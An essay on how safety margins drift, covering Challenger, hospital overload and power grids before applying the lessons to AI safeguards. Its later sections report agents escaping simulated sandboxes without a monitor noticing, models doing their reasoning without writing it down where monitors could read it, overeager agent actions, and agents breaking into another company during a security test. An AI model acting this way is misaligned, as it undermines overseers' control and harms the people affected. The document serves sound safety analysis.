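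Multiple layers of defence make the drift harder to see. If someone breaches one defence, nothing visible happens, because the others still hold. Rasmussen concludes that where cost pressure dominates, layered defences are "likely to degenerate systematically through time". The safety of one person's shortcut also depends on shortcuts in other departments, which that person usually doesn't know about.

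Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, killing 193 people. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had all made the ship less stable. Managers had also put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a route with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure. Different parts of the business made these decisions at different times, and each decision made sense as a way to make that part more efficient. Rasmussen thinks that if the final mistake in such a case hadn't happened, another would probably have triggered the accident later.

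The account fits Zeebrugge well, and Rasmussen says court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl show the same migration. But these are all accidents, and his diagram has no units, so it can't predict how fast an organisation will drift or how much margin it has left. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift. That shows his assumptions are enough to produce it, but not that real companies behave this way.

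### Spare capacity becomes output

Rasmussen also doubted that widening a margin would help for long, because people adapt to it, as drivers may do when their cars get better brakes. David Woods, who studies how complex systems cope with surprises, made a similar point in a 2025 interview on the podcast Counter Errorism. According to the interview's summary, leaders rarely use a new capability to reduce the workload or build a buffer. They use it to do more, faster and in more complicated ways, which takes the system back to its limit.

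Woods calls this the law of stretched systems. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, trace it to Hirschhorn's remark that "every system always operates at its capacity" and apply it to hospitals. In one large US hospital, patient A's operation was nearly over, but a full recovery room was holding up the operating room. Patient B, in the recovery room, needed an intensive care bed. Patient C was in that bed, though well enough for an ordinary ward. Patient D was in the ward bed C needed, ready to go home but waiting for a relative to collect him.

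Cook and Rasmussen call this "going solid", after nuclear slang for a boiler that has filled completely with water. A boiler is manageable while it has some steam in it, but its behaviour changes suddenly when the steam is gone. A hospital with empty beds can likewise absorb a busy night in one unit, but this one stayed full for about five weeks.

A full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients, so its finances may improve. Staff also protect themselves against bed shortages in ways that make the shortages worse. For example, a doctor may keep a recovered patient in intensive care to save the bed for someone arriving after surgery.

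Spare capacity probably tends to disappear unless someone has the authority to defend it, because it costs money every day and is needed only on rare days. But it doesn't always disappear. Cook and Rasmussen say that most hospitals used to have enough slack to absorb surges. The loss matters because performance collapses past the boundary rather than declining gently, which Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls brittleness.

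### How deviations become normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had known for years that the gas was eroding O-rings, but they kept approving launches. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed this to the "normalisation of deviance", in which people come to accept a departure from the expected as normal because nothing goes wrong.

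Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the warnings looked before the shuttle accident. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that they seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually, damage became so common that it seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted.

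On the eve of the launch, Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, argued that the main O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, according to Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made*. The design hadn't allowed for any erosion, but Thiokol was now measuring the margin from the worst damage to date.

NASA held a four-tier review before each flight, meant to challenge the engineers' judgement. All four tiers relied on analysis from the same project groups, so they mostly confirmed what those groups had already decided. NASA's internal safety staff couldn't run their own tests, and the agency had cut their numbers. Vaughan also blames a culture in which schedules and budgets competed with engineering. NASA still stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct. Schedule and budget pressure mattered most for ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to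 tolerate.

After Challenger, NASA reorganised its safety work, but the new safety office didn't get the direct authority the official inquiry had called for. Safety offices at the agency's centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw. Other improvements faded, partly because of budget decisions by the White House and Congress. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia was lost with its crew after insulating foam struck it during launch. Foam had been coming off for years, and a few days after the accident the programme's manager said, "We were comfortable with it."

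### Backups as a reason to take risks

The joint on Challenger had a second O-ring as a backup, and the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the backup helped cause the accident. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which is mainly about nuclear security, he warned against responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by simply posting more guards. Long extracts from the paper in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* give three ways extra protection can backfire.

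An added part can destroy the others. Sagan assumes that 40% of aircraft engine failures are violent enough to disable every other engine. Suppose, to make the arithmetic easy, that each engine has a 10% chance of failing and the aircraft can fly on one. With one engine, the chance of a crash is 10%. With two, it falls to 8.2%, but with three it rises to 11.5%, because any of the three could fail violently. Sagan says Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

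Sagan also points out that people, unlike pumps, know when they have a backup and may leave the work to it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, but it crashed because of switches that someone had apparently installed upside down.

Loads grow because of Sagan's third effect, overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risk. He writes that safety caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away.

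He sees the Challenger launch the same way. Thiokol's managers at first supported a delay because of the cold, then changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring. One official later said that if the first ring didn't seal, "we had faith in the secondary". But the cold stiffened both rings, so it weakened the backup just as the managers came to rely on it more.

Sagan presents this as a rival to Vaughan's account, which he thinks doesn't explain why nobody demanded more time that night. He also rejects the older view that officials knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule, since they had raised the danger of cold and followed the rules for discussing it. Sagan's and Vaughan's explanations seem compatible. Vaughan's better explains the years of accepted erosion, and the managers' recollections support Sagan's explanation of the final decision.

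The size of these effects is much less certain. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had published data on how strongly guards shirk. Sagan had assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried multiplying by a fixed factor instead. The table gives the chance that at least one guard is effective:

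| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard multiplies by 0.85 | Each new guard multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards could be useless or nearly perfect, depending on an assumption that nobody had tested. Bunn suggested getting actual figures from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage. He added that more guards might even make each one more effective, since guards who expect to lose a fight may run away.

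Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three effects together in *How a System Backfires*. Overcompensation alone didn't make extra guards counterproductive, but it left the system in a state where a common-cause failure easily could. That fits Challenger, where trust in the backup was harmless until something weakened both O-rings.

### The OPA model

A power grid can drift towards its limit even if nobody becomes complacent. *An initial model for complex dynamics in electric power system blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2001) described two opposing forces, the growth in demand and the capacity that engineers add. This work led to the OPA model, which simulates both cascades within a day and the growth of the grid over many years.

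*Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (2020) used a version with 400 nodes and 617 lines. It works roughly like this:

1. Demand rises a little every day, adding up to 2% a year.
2. Each line has a small chance of failing at random.
3. The model works out how to meet demand with the lines that are left. Any line this overloads may fail too, which can start a cascade.
4. After a blackout, engineers repair the lines that failed and multiply their capacity by a fixed factor. They do the same for lines that were overloaded, but leave all the others alone.

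The model also adds generating capacity when the spare amount falls to a set level.

When the grid has plenty of margin, blackouts are rare, so engineers upgrade very little and demand catches up. Near the critical point, where one failure causes about one more on average, blackouts become larger and more frequent. They lead to more upgrades, which restore some of the margin. The grid settles near the critical point, where upgrades balance the growth in demand. Physicists call this self-organised criticality, because the system reaches the critical point without anyone intending it to.

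A single power line shows the effect. *Resilience and performance of the power grid* (2020), which applied OPA to Spain's Balearic Islands, counts a line as overloaded at 90% of its limit. Suppose a line starts at 60%, its load grows by 2% a year, and engineers add 5% to its capacity whenever it becomes overloaded. The line first becomes overloaded after about 20 years. Each upgrade then leaves the load at about 86% of the new limit, and growth brings it back to 90% in two and a half years. The line never regains its original margin, even though engineers keep adding capacity.

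The margin disappears because engineers upgrade a line only after trouble, not because of growth alone. If they instead strengthened the same line whenever it reached 70%, it would stay between 67% and 70%. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) used a simpler grid model with upgrades after each failure, and likewise looked for maintenance strategies that would move the grid away from the critical point and suppress large blackouts.

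It is less clear that real grids behave like this. The model's developers have tested it against a detailed representation of the western North American grid, as described in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* (Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues). But *Scale-free cascading failures* argues that there isn't enough statistical evidence of self-organisation in real grids. It supports another explanation, that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do, with a few places having enormous demand. If so, very large blackouts needn't be a sign of drift.

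Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) also treat self-organisation as a conjecture in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*. They note that simulations which remove every overloaded part at once, instead of one at a time, tend to produce either small or very large blackouts, with few in between. The feedback between growth and repair is convincing as a mechanism, but it is an open question whether it takes a particular grid all the way to its critical point.

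### What a clean record can prove

Long periods without an accident encourage all these kinds of drift, so it is worth working out how much safety they prove. Suppose a system has the same chance of failure, p, in each of n independent trials. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

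(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 1 in 20.

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. The rule gives an upper limit on the risk of 3/24, or 12.5%, and the exact formula gives 11.7%, so the record was consistent with losing a shuttle on about one flight in nine. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 (Hackaday, *Books You Should Read*, 2017). The flights couldn't settle the disagreement, because even at a risk of 1 in 100 there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights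 in a row. Supporting the managers' figure would have taken about 300,000 safe flights. The shuttle programme eventually lost two of its 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Even the limit of one in nine applied only to conditions like those of the earlier flights. Thiokol's engineers had used data from those flights to advise against launching below 53°F (12°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The morning of the launch was much colder. No earlier flight had launched in such cold, so n was zero and the rule gives no limit.

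Growing load causes the same problem more gradually. Suppose a service has run for 1,000 days without failing, which puts its failure rate below about 0.3% a day. But if the load passed its previous peak 30 days ago and has stayed above it, only those 30 days are evidence about the present load, and the failure rate could be as high as about 10% a day. Tests at higher loads are more useful because, if risk never falls as load rises, surviving a heavy load is also evidence about lighter ones.

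In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods says that reliability is a record of the past, and that relying on it assumes the future will be the same. The record may still hold more information than a count of disasters. The shuttle had no disasters in 24 flights, but it had many eroded O-rings, and each was a partial failure of a part that was not supposed to erode at all.

### Organisations that keep their margins

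Some organisations do dangerous work for decades with very few serious accidents. Around 1990 Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied several of them, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations are the main evidence that drift is not inevitable.

People in high-reliability organisations try not to take past success as a guarantee of safety, and they invite doubt and minority opinions, according to the chapter *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*. Cook and Rasmussen write that every organisation has a working limit, somewhere short of the real boundary, that it tries not to cross. In most organisations, people cross it now and then, nothing happens, and the limit gradually moves outwards. High-reliability organisations keep the limit fairly fixed, work in small steps, and agree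 on how close to it they are. They also usually have strong regulators, as US airlines and nuclear plants do, which probably helps because the people under pressure to move the limit can't do so alone.

Air traffic control has a principle that directly counters the law of stretched systems by requiring the margin to grow before the load does. If more traffic could affect safety, then "improvement in safety is a prerequisite for any future capacity increase", according to an article in *Systems Thinking for Safety*. This principle doesn't show what controllers' employers have done. The fall in recorded common-cause failures at US nuclear plants is better evidence, but it covers only equipment.

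This research is also somewhat circular, because the researchers chose these organisations for their good safety records. A longer record is stronger evidence of safety. If controllers handle 7 million flights in a year without a fatal crash, the rule of three puts the risk below about one in 2 million per flight. An aircraft carrier's record is far shorter, so luck could explain more of it.

High-reliability organisations seem to differ from NASA in more than discipline. NASA had many rules and formal reviews, and Vaughan found that following them made people more confident that the shuttle was safe. The more important difference may be that NASA revised what it considered acceptable based on its experience, while high-reliability organisations are slower to relax their standards after a safe outcome.

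The sociologist Charles Perrow took a pessimistic view in the 1980s, arguing that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, because adding safeguards adds complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique from MIT, accepts that redundancy adds complexity and encourages risk-taking, but objects that Perrow considered no other engineering remedy. If that objection is right, his argument is a reason to be careful about adding layers but doesn't prove that every margin will vanish.

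### Whether drift is visible in time

Most accounts of drift are written by people who already know the outcome. *When Principles Erode* (2026), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), finds the same pattern in Challenger, Columbia and the troubled Starliner test flight that began in 2024: people discounted weak signals until failure "became inevitable". But something went wrong in all three cases. Testing whether the pattern predicts accidents would also require counting the organisations that discounted weak signals and had no accident. That would be hard because, as Vaughan's evidence shows, the signs of danger at NASA looked ambiguous until the accidents made them clear.

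Cook and Rasmussen accept that only an accident shows for certain where the boundary lies, so no organisation knows its exact distance from it. But an organisation can know whether its load is rising and whether it has relaxed its own limits. A hospital can count its empty beds, and NASA could have counted how often it accepted erosion that it had once considered a fault. In 2005, Cook and Rasmussen found that most safety efforts tried to resist the pressures or move the boundaries, and few measured where the organisation stood. Rasmussen preferred to identify the boundaries and make them visible to the people working near them. He thought this might be safer than requiring a very wide margin, which people would use up unpredictably.

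In at least one case, investigators recognised the pattern before a disaster. In 2000, after NASA lost several Mars missions, they found that pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper" and poor feedback about shrinking safety margins had led managers to accept more and more risk. Woods, in *How to Design a Safety Organization*, points out that the Columbia inquiry reached the same diagnosis three years later. The earlier investigators were right about how the agency was making decisions, but they were studying Mars probes, and no one could have predicted from their diagnosis that a piece of foam would cause the next failure.

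## What loads do AI safeguards carry, and how fast are they growing?

The right measure of load is less obvious for an AI system's safeguards than for a hospital, which can count its empty beds. For human reviewers, it is simply the number of cases per day.

A filter's load is harder to measure. Too many requests can overwhelm the computers it runs on, as in a retry storm, but the provider can buy more computers. Otherwise, the number of requests doesn't affect how the filter checks each one, so more requests lead to more misses but not a higher miss rate.

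A filter's miss rate rises when the cases get harder. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands) now do longer and more specialised work, and the danger in a single step can be hard to see. More capable models are probably also worth more effort to misuse. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the share of hard cases grows. It seems fair to call difficulty a load, since enough of it defeats the layer. But difficulty has no agreed unit, so nobody can state a filter's capacity for it as a number.

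| Layer | What loads it | What overload looks like | Where the excess goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Better disguised or more persistent harmful requests | The model helps when it should decline | Filters and monitors |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | The number of requests, and the share that are hard to judge | Slow replies, unchecked requests or a higher miss rate | Monitors, account enforcement and, for doubtful cases, human reviewers |
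| Monitors of actions or reasoning | The number and length of agent tasks, and steps that reveal little | Missed dangers or too many false alarms | Automatic blocks and human reviewers |
| Human review | Cases per day, and the time each one needs | A backlog, or approval without close reading | Often nowhere, so harmful cases go ahead |
| Account enforcement | The number of abusive users, and how fast they open new accounts | Bans that come too late | Back to the refusals and filters, which face the same users again |

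Several layers pass their doubtful cases to human reviewers. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automated safeguards or human review. Human review is also the slowest layer for a provider to expand.

### Ten times the actions

Suppose one in every 1,000 actions by an AI system is harmful, and the layers of safeguards together miss 1% of the harmful ones. Then one action in 100,000 is harmful and gets past every layer. That makes 10 misses a day if the system takes 1 million actions a day, and 100 if it takes 10 million, even though no layer has got worse.

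Tenfold growth in use doesn't change the risk to a user who takes the same number of actions as before, but the total number of misses matters to a provider or a government. If one miss in 1,000 does serious damage, a rise from 10 misses a day to 100 means a serious incident every 10 days instead of every 100. To get back to 10 misses a day, the layers would have to miss only 0.1% of harmful actions instead of 1%. Tenfold growth therefore increases total misses as much as removing an independent layer that stops nine harmful actions in ten.

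This kind of growth has no threshold, because misses simply rise in proportion to use. Human review does have one.

### When reviewers fall behind

Suppose that a team can read 2,000 cases a day and that a monitor flags 1% of actions. At 100,000 actions a day, the team receives 1,000 cases and has time to spare. At 200,000 it is exactly full. At 300,000 it receives 3,000 cases and falls 1,000 further behind every day. Hiring half as many people again would solve the problem until the next increase. Without them, there are four choices:

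- The reviewers skip 1,000 cases a day. If they choose at random, they leave about a third of the dangerous ones unread.
- They skim. Each case gets two thirds of the time it had before, and the miss rate rises by an amount that nobody knows in advance.
- The provider raises the monitor's threshold, so that it flags only 0.67% of actions. This is better than skipping at random if the cases it drops are less dangerous than average, but nobody looks at any of them.
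- The provider slows the system, by capping it at 200,000 actions a day or by making flagged actions wait for a reviewer. Without a cap, the queue reaches 30,000 cases after 30 days, and a new case waits 15 days.

Of these, only slowing the system keeps the protection intact, and users notice it immediately. The other three can look like normal operation.

Anthropic has measured the drawbacks of a higher threshold in its coding agent, Claude Code. In the agent's "auto mode", a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks risky actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first is quick and errs towards blocking, and the second uses written reasoning to re-check what the first flags.

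| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

An action is "overeager" if it goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting files the agent was supposed to tidy. At 300,000 harmless actions a day, the first stage alone would block 25,500 of them and both stages together 1,200. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually has to find another way. But if every block went to the team of 2,000, only the two-stage version would leave the team time for other work, and that version misses more than twice as many overeager actions as the first stage alone. Its 17% miss rate comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 29%.

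### How much work agents do

*Research acceleration* (2026), by OpenAI's own researchers, gives the clearest figures on volume, comparing the hours that agents run with the hours that people work. According to Inc. Russia, a letter that AISI sent to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026 has earlier and later figures. The last column of the table, calculated by division, shows how long a person could spend checking each hour of agent work if they did nothing else all day.

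| 2026 | Agent work per eight-hour human workday | Time available to check each agent hour |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | About half a workday | 2 hours |
| Before June | Less than 1 workday | More than 1 hour |
| Mid-August | 3.1 workdays | 19 minutes |
| AISI's November letter | Nearly 6 workdays | 10 minutes |

Agent work per researcher rose about twelvefold in less than a year. An hour of an agent's time isn't the same as an hour of a person's, and much of the work may need no checking, but researchers clearly have less time to check each hour of it. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

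OpenAI's researchers are an extreme case, but use is growing quickly elsewhere too. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Among individual users, the share who gave it at least one task that would take a skilled person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. If the number of individual users also grew about fivefold, about 50 times as many of them gave it such tasks. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

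OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May, 25.6% of individual users in its sample had made a request estimated at more than eight hours, and 70.2% had made one estimated at more than an hour. An AI model produced these estimates, and the paper treats them as directional rather than exact. Among OpenAI's own staff, the heaviest 1% of daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. In an Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week.

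The tasks that agents can finish alone are also getting longer. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). That is nearly sixfold growth a year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put the doubling time for software tasks at about 4.2 months, or roughly sevenfold growth a year. Two later models beat AISI's trend, and by May they were completing nearly all of the longest tasks in its test set, so the tests could no longer measure them well. A monitor has more steps to judge in a longer task, and the harm may lie in how the steps combine.

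None of these figures counts harmful cases, and the evidence on misuse is much more limited. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). That would be more than six times the earlier monthly average. The load on providers' safeguards may not have grown as much, because better detection could explain part of the rise and attackers may have used models without those safeguards.

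### How closely people read what they approve

By default, Claude Code used to ask users before it ran a command or changed a file, which made them a layer of human review. In its account of building auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research company run a controlled study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

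The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what, and they worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects. They may have been less careful than they would be at work. Some of the decline may also have another cause, such as careful people working slowly and answering fewer prompts. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a check that many users probably regard as their main protection.

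People do review some decisions closely. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are presumably rarer and easier to disagree with. If so, reviewers might do better with a few important decisions than with hundreds of small ones, though the rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

Many users have reduced the load of approving an agent's actions by turning off or bypassing the checks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that automatically approved certain shell commands, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found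 that experienced users were more likely to let the agent run without manual approval. As a result, the agent does more and they check a smaller share of its work. Anthropic took the finding as a sign of growing trust, but noted that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to their taste.

### Monitors with less to read

Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while it works. These monitors lose capacity if the model can do the difficult part without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

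In one of AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and did so without writing out any working, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Previously tested models had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

AISI also tested whether agents could escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts made by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate for the newest model AISI tested was 32%, so it hasn't risen with every new model. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off, and it refused to try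 in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16% of its runs in the weakest one ended in an undetected escape. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's internal design have the same effect. Later training by trial and error and training on text from other models can each give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call the ability to reason without writing and the ability to control written reasoning imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect more capable models to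 be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

If so, the same improvements that bring agents more work would leave their monitors with less to read. At Surfside, too, load rose while capacity fell. The comparison is limited, though, because in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the research.

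Providers can also keep some of this capacity by paying for more computing power. Earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model that writes out long reasoning sometimes matches a stronger model that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power for the same result, so providers trying to cut costs have a reason to choose the stronger one.

### Slowing down until the safeguards catch up

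In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported this pause and a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, to improve its security and alignment.

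The release pause is the more direct evidence about load, because a company that could already identify misuse well enough would have little reason to give up the revenue from a new model. The pause doesn't show that the filters for existing models are overloaded, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic seems to be following a principle like the air traffic controllers', that safety has to improve before traffic increases.

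Slowing one part of a system can move the load elsewhere. In August, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run the Astra model, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training and experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But researchers ran other models on the freed machines, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total activity hardly changed. The restriction may still have worked as intended, since the other models presumably needed less protection. Load could also move between companies. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and Anthropic's announcement, so customers who wanted something newer could switch to one of those.

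### Safeguards that are improving

Some safeguards keep their capacity as load grows. In the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic also ran the auto mode classifier on the same dangerous commands. It blocked 89% of them, and its performance stayed level however long the session was. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic also benefits if customers trust auto mode, but the gap between the classifier and the testers in the controlled study is too large to dismiss.

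The classifier has also improved. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across the shared attacks and a separate hidden set fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were unusually adversarial, so neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use.

AISI found similar progress in the safeguards against misuse. In December 2025 it reported that its testers needed several hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes for an earlier generation. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement, although the testers could still get past the protections of every system they tried. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz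 considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate for what is coming, but accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

AI reviewers can grow with the load in a way that human teams can't. Monitoring can use about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks, according to OpenAI figures in irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. That share stays the same as use grows, provided that each check doesn't become more difficult. AISI expects companies to hand more review to AI if agents produce more code and experiments than people can check. How much protection this adds depends partly on whether the AI reviewers make the same mistakes as the systems they review.

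Some of the new capacity is already turning into more output, as the law of stretched systems predicts. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets agents work longer without interruption, and reports that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. A person or another AI system then has to review those changes.

In auto mode, Claude Code also goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, so people review the most troublesome sessions. The user may be more alert than the testers were because they have seen few prompts until then, or they may have stopped following the work hours earlier. Anthropic's published figures don't cover how well people review at that point.

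## What do the layers of an AI deployment have in common?

AI reviewers may share blind spots with the agents they check, and the other layers of a deployment can share weaknesses too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of defence in depth that combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. One company can supply all of these, train them in similar ways and run them on the same computers, so we can't assume they are independent.

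### Six possible shared dependencies

The layers may share a base model or vendor, training data, a training method, the tests used to approve them, software, or staff. Nuclear engineers call such shared features coupling factors. Companies have documented some of them in real AI systems, while others are inferred from research. Even a documented link shows only that two layers could fail together, not how often they do.

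In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent and the classifier that approves or blocks its actions come from the same vendor. When Anthropic described the mode, the classifier was itself a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. An overeager agent makes much the same mistake. This may point to a shared weakness, though a vague instruction could mislead any reviewer, including a human.

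*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if one model writes, defends and tests a program, some defects will escape all three stages. Using models from different vendors would probably help only partly. The paper cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

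Microsoft's cloud AI service uses the same set of classifiers to check the user's prompt and the model's reply, so a gap in the classifiers' training data would weaken both checks. Microsoft trained and tested the classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others. The model's own refusals may also be weaker in languages the classifiers handle poorly, since the International AI Safety Report cites research in which chatbots behaved worse in languages that were rare in their training data.

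Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has documented an example of layers sharing software. Its safety classifier runs in the same data stream as the agent it reviews, because a separate connection would delay every reviewed action. If the stream breaks, stopping both is safe, like turning the signals red at Gothenburg, but letting the agent continue without its reviewer is not.

Layers can depend on the same staff when a person has to act on their alarms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in a security test, and that on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the monitors that read models' reasoning now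 also page researchers and security engineers. Two monitors can therefore detect a problem separately but rely on the same people to judge it.

The evidence on shared tests is less direct. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examined ten filter models from seven organisations and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts. The study suggests that public test questions may have leaked into the filters' training data. If a company used the same public tests to approve its model and its filters, all of them could score well and still be weak against new prompts. NVIDIA built one of the ten filters on Meta's Llama 3.1, so a company that used it to guard a Llama chatbot would rely on the same family of base models for both layers, even though they came from different suppliers.

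The effect of a shared training method is also mostly inferred. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that the large model's weaknesses may pass to every model distilled from it. A filter distilled from the model it guards could therefore inherit the weaknesses it is meant to compensate for.

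### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

The most systematic comparison of training methods so far is theoretical. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether seven techniques for making AI safe would fail under the same conditions:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they like more common.
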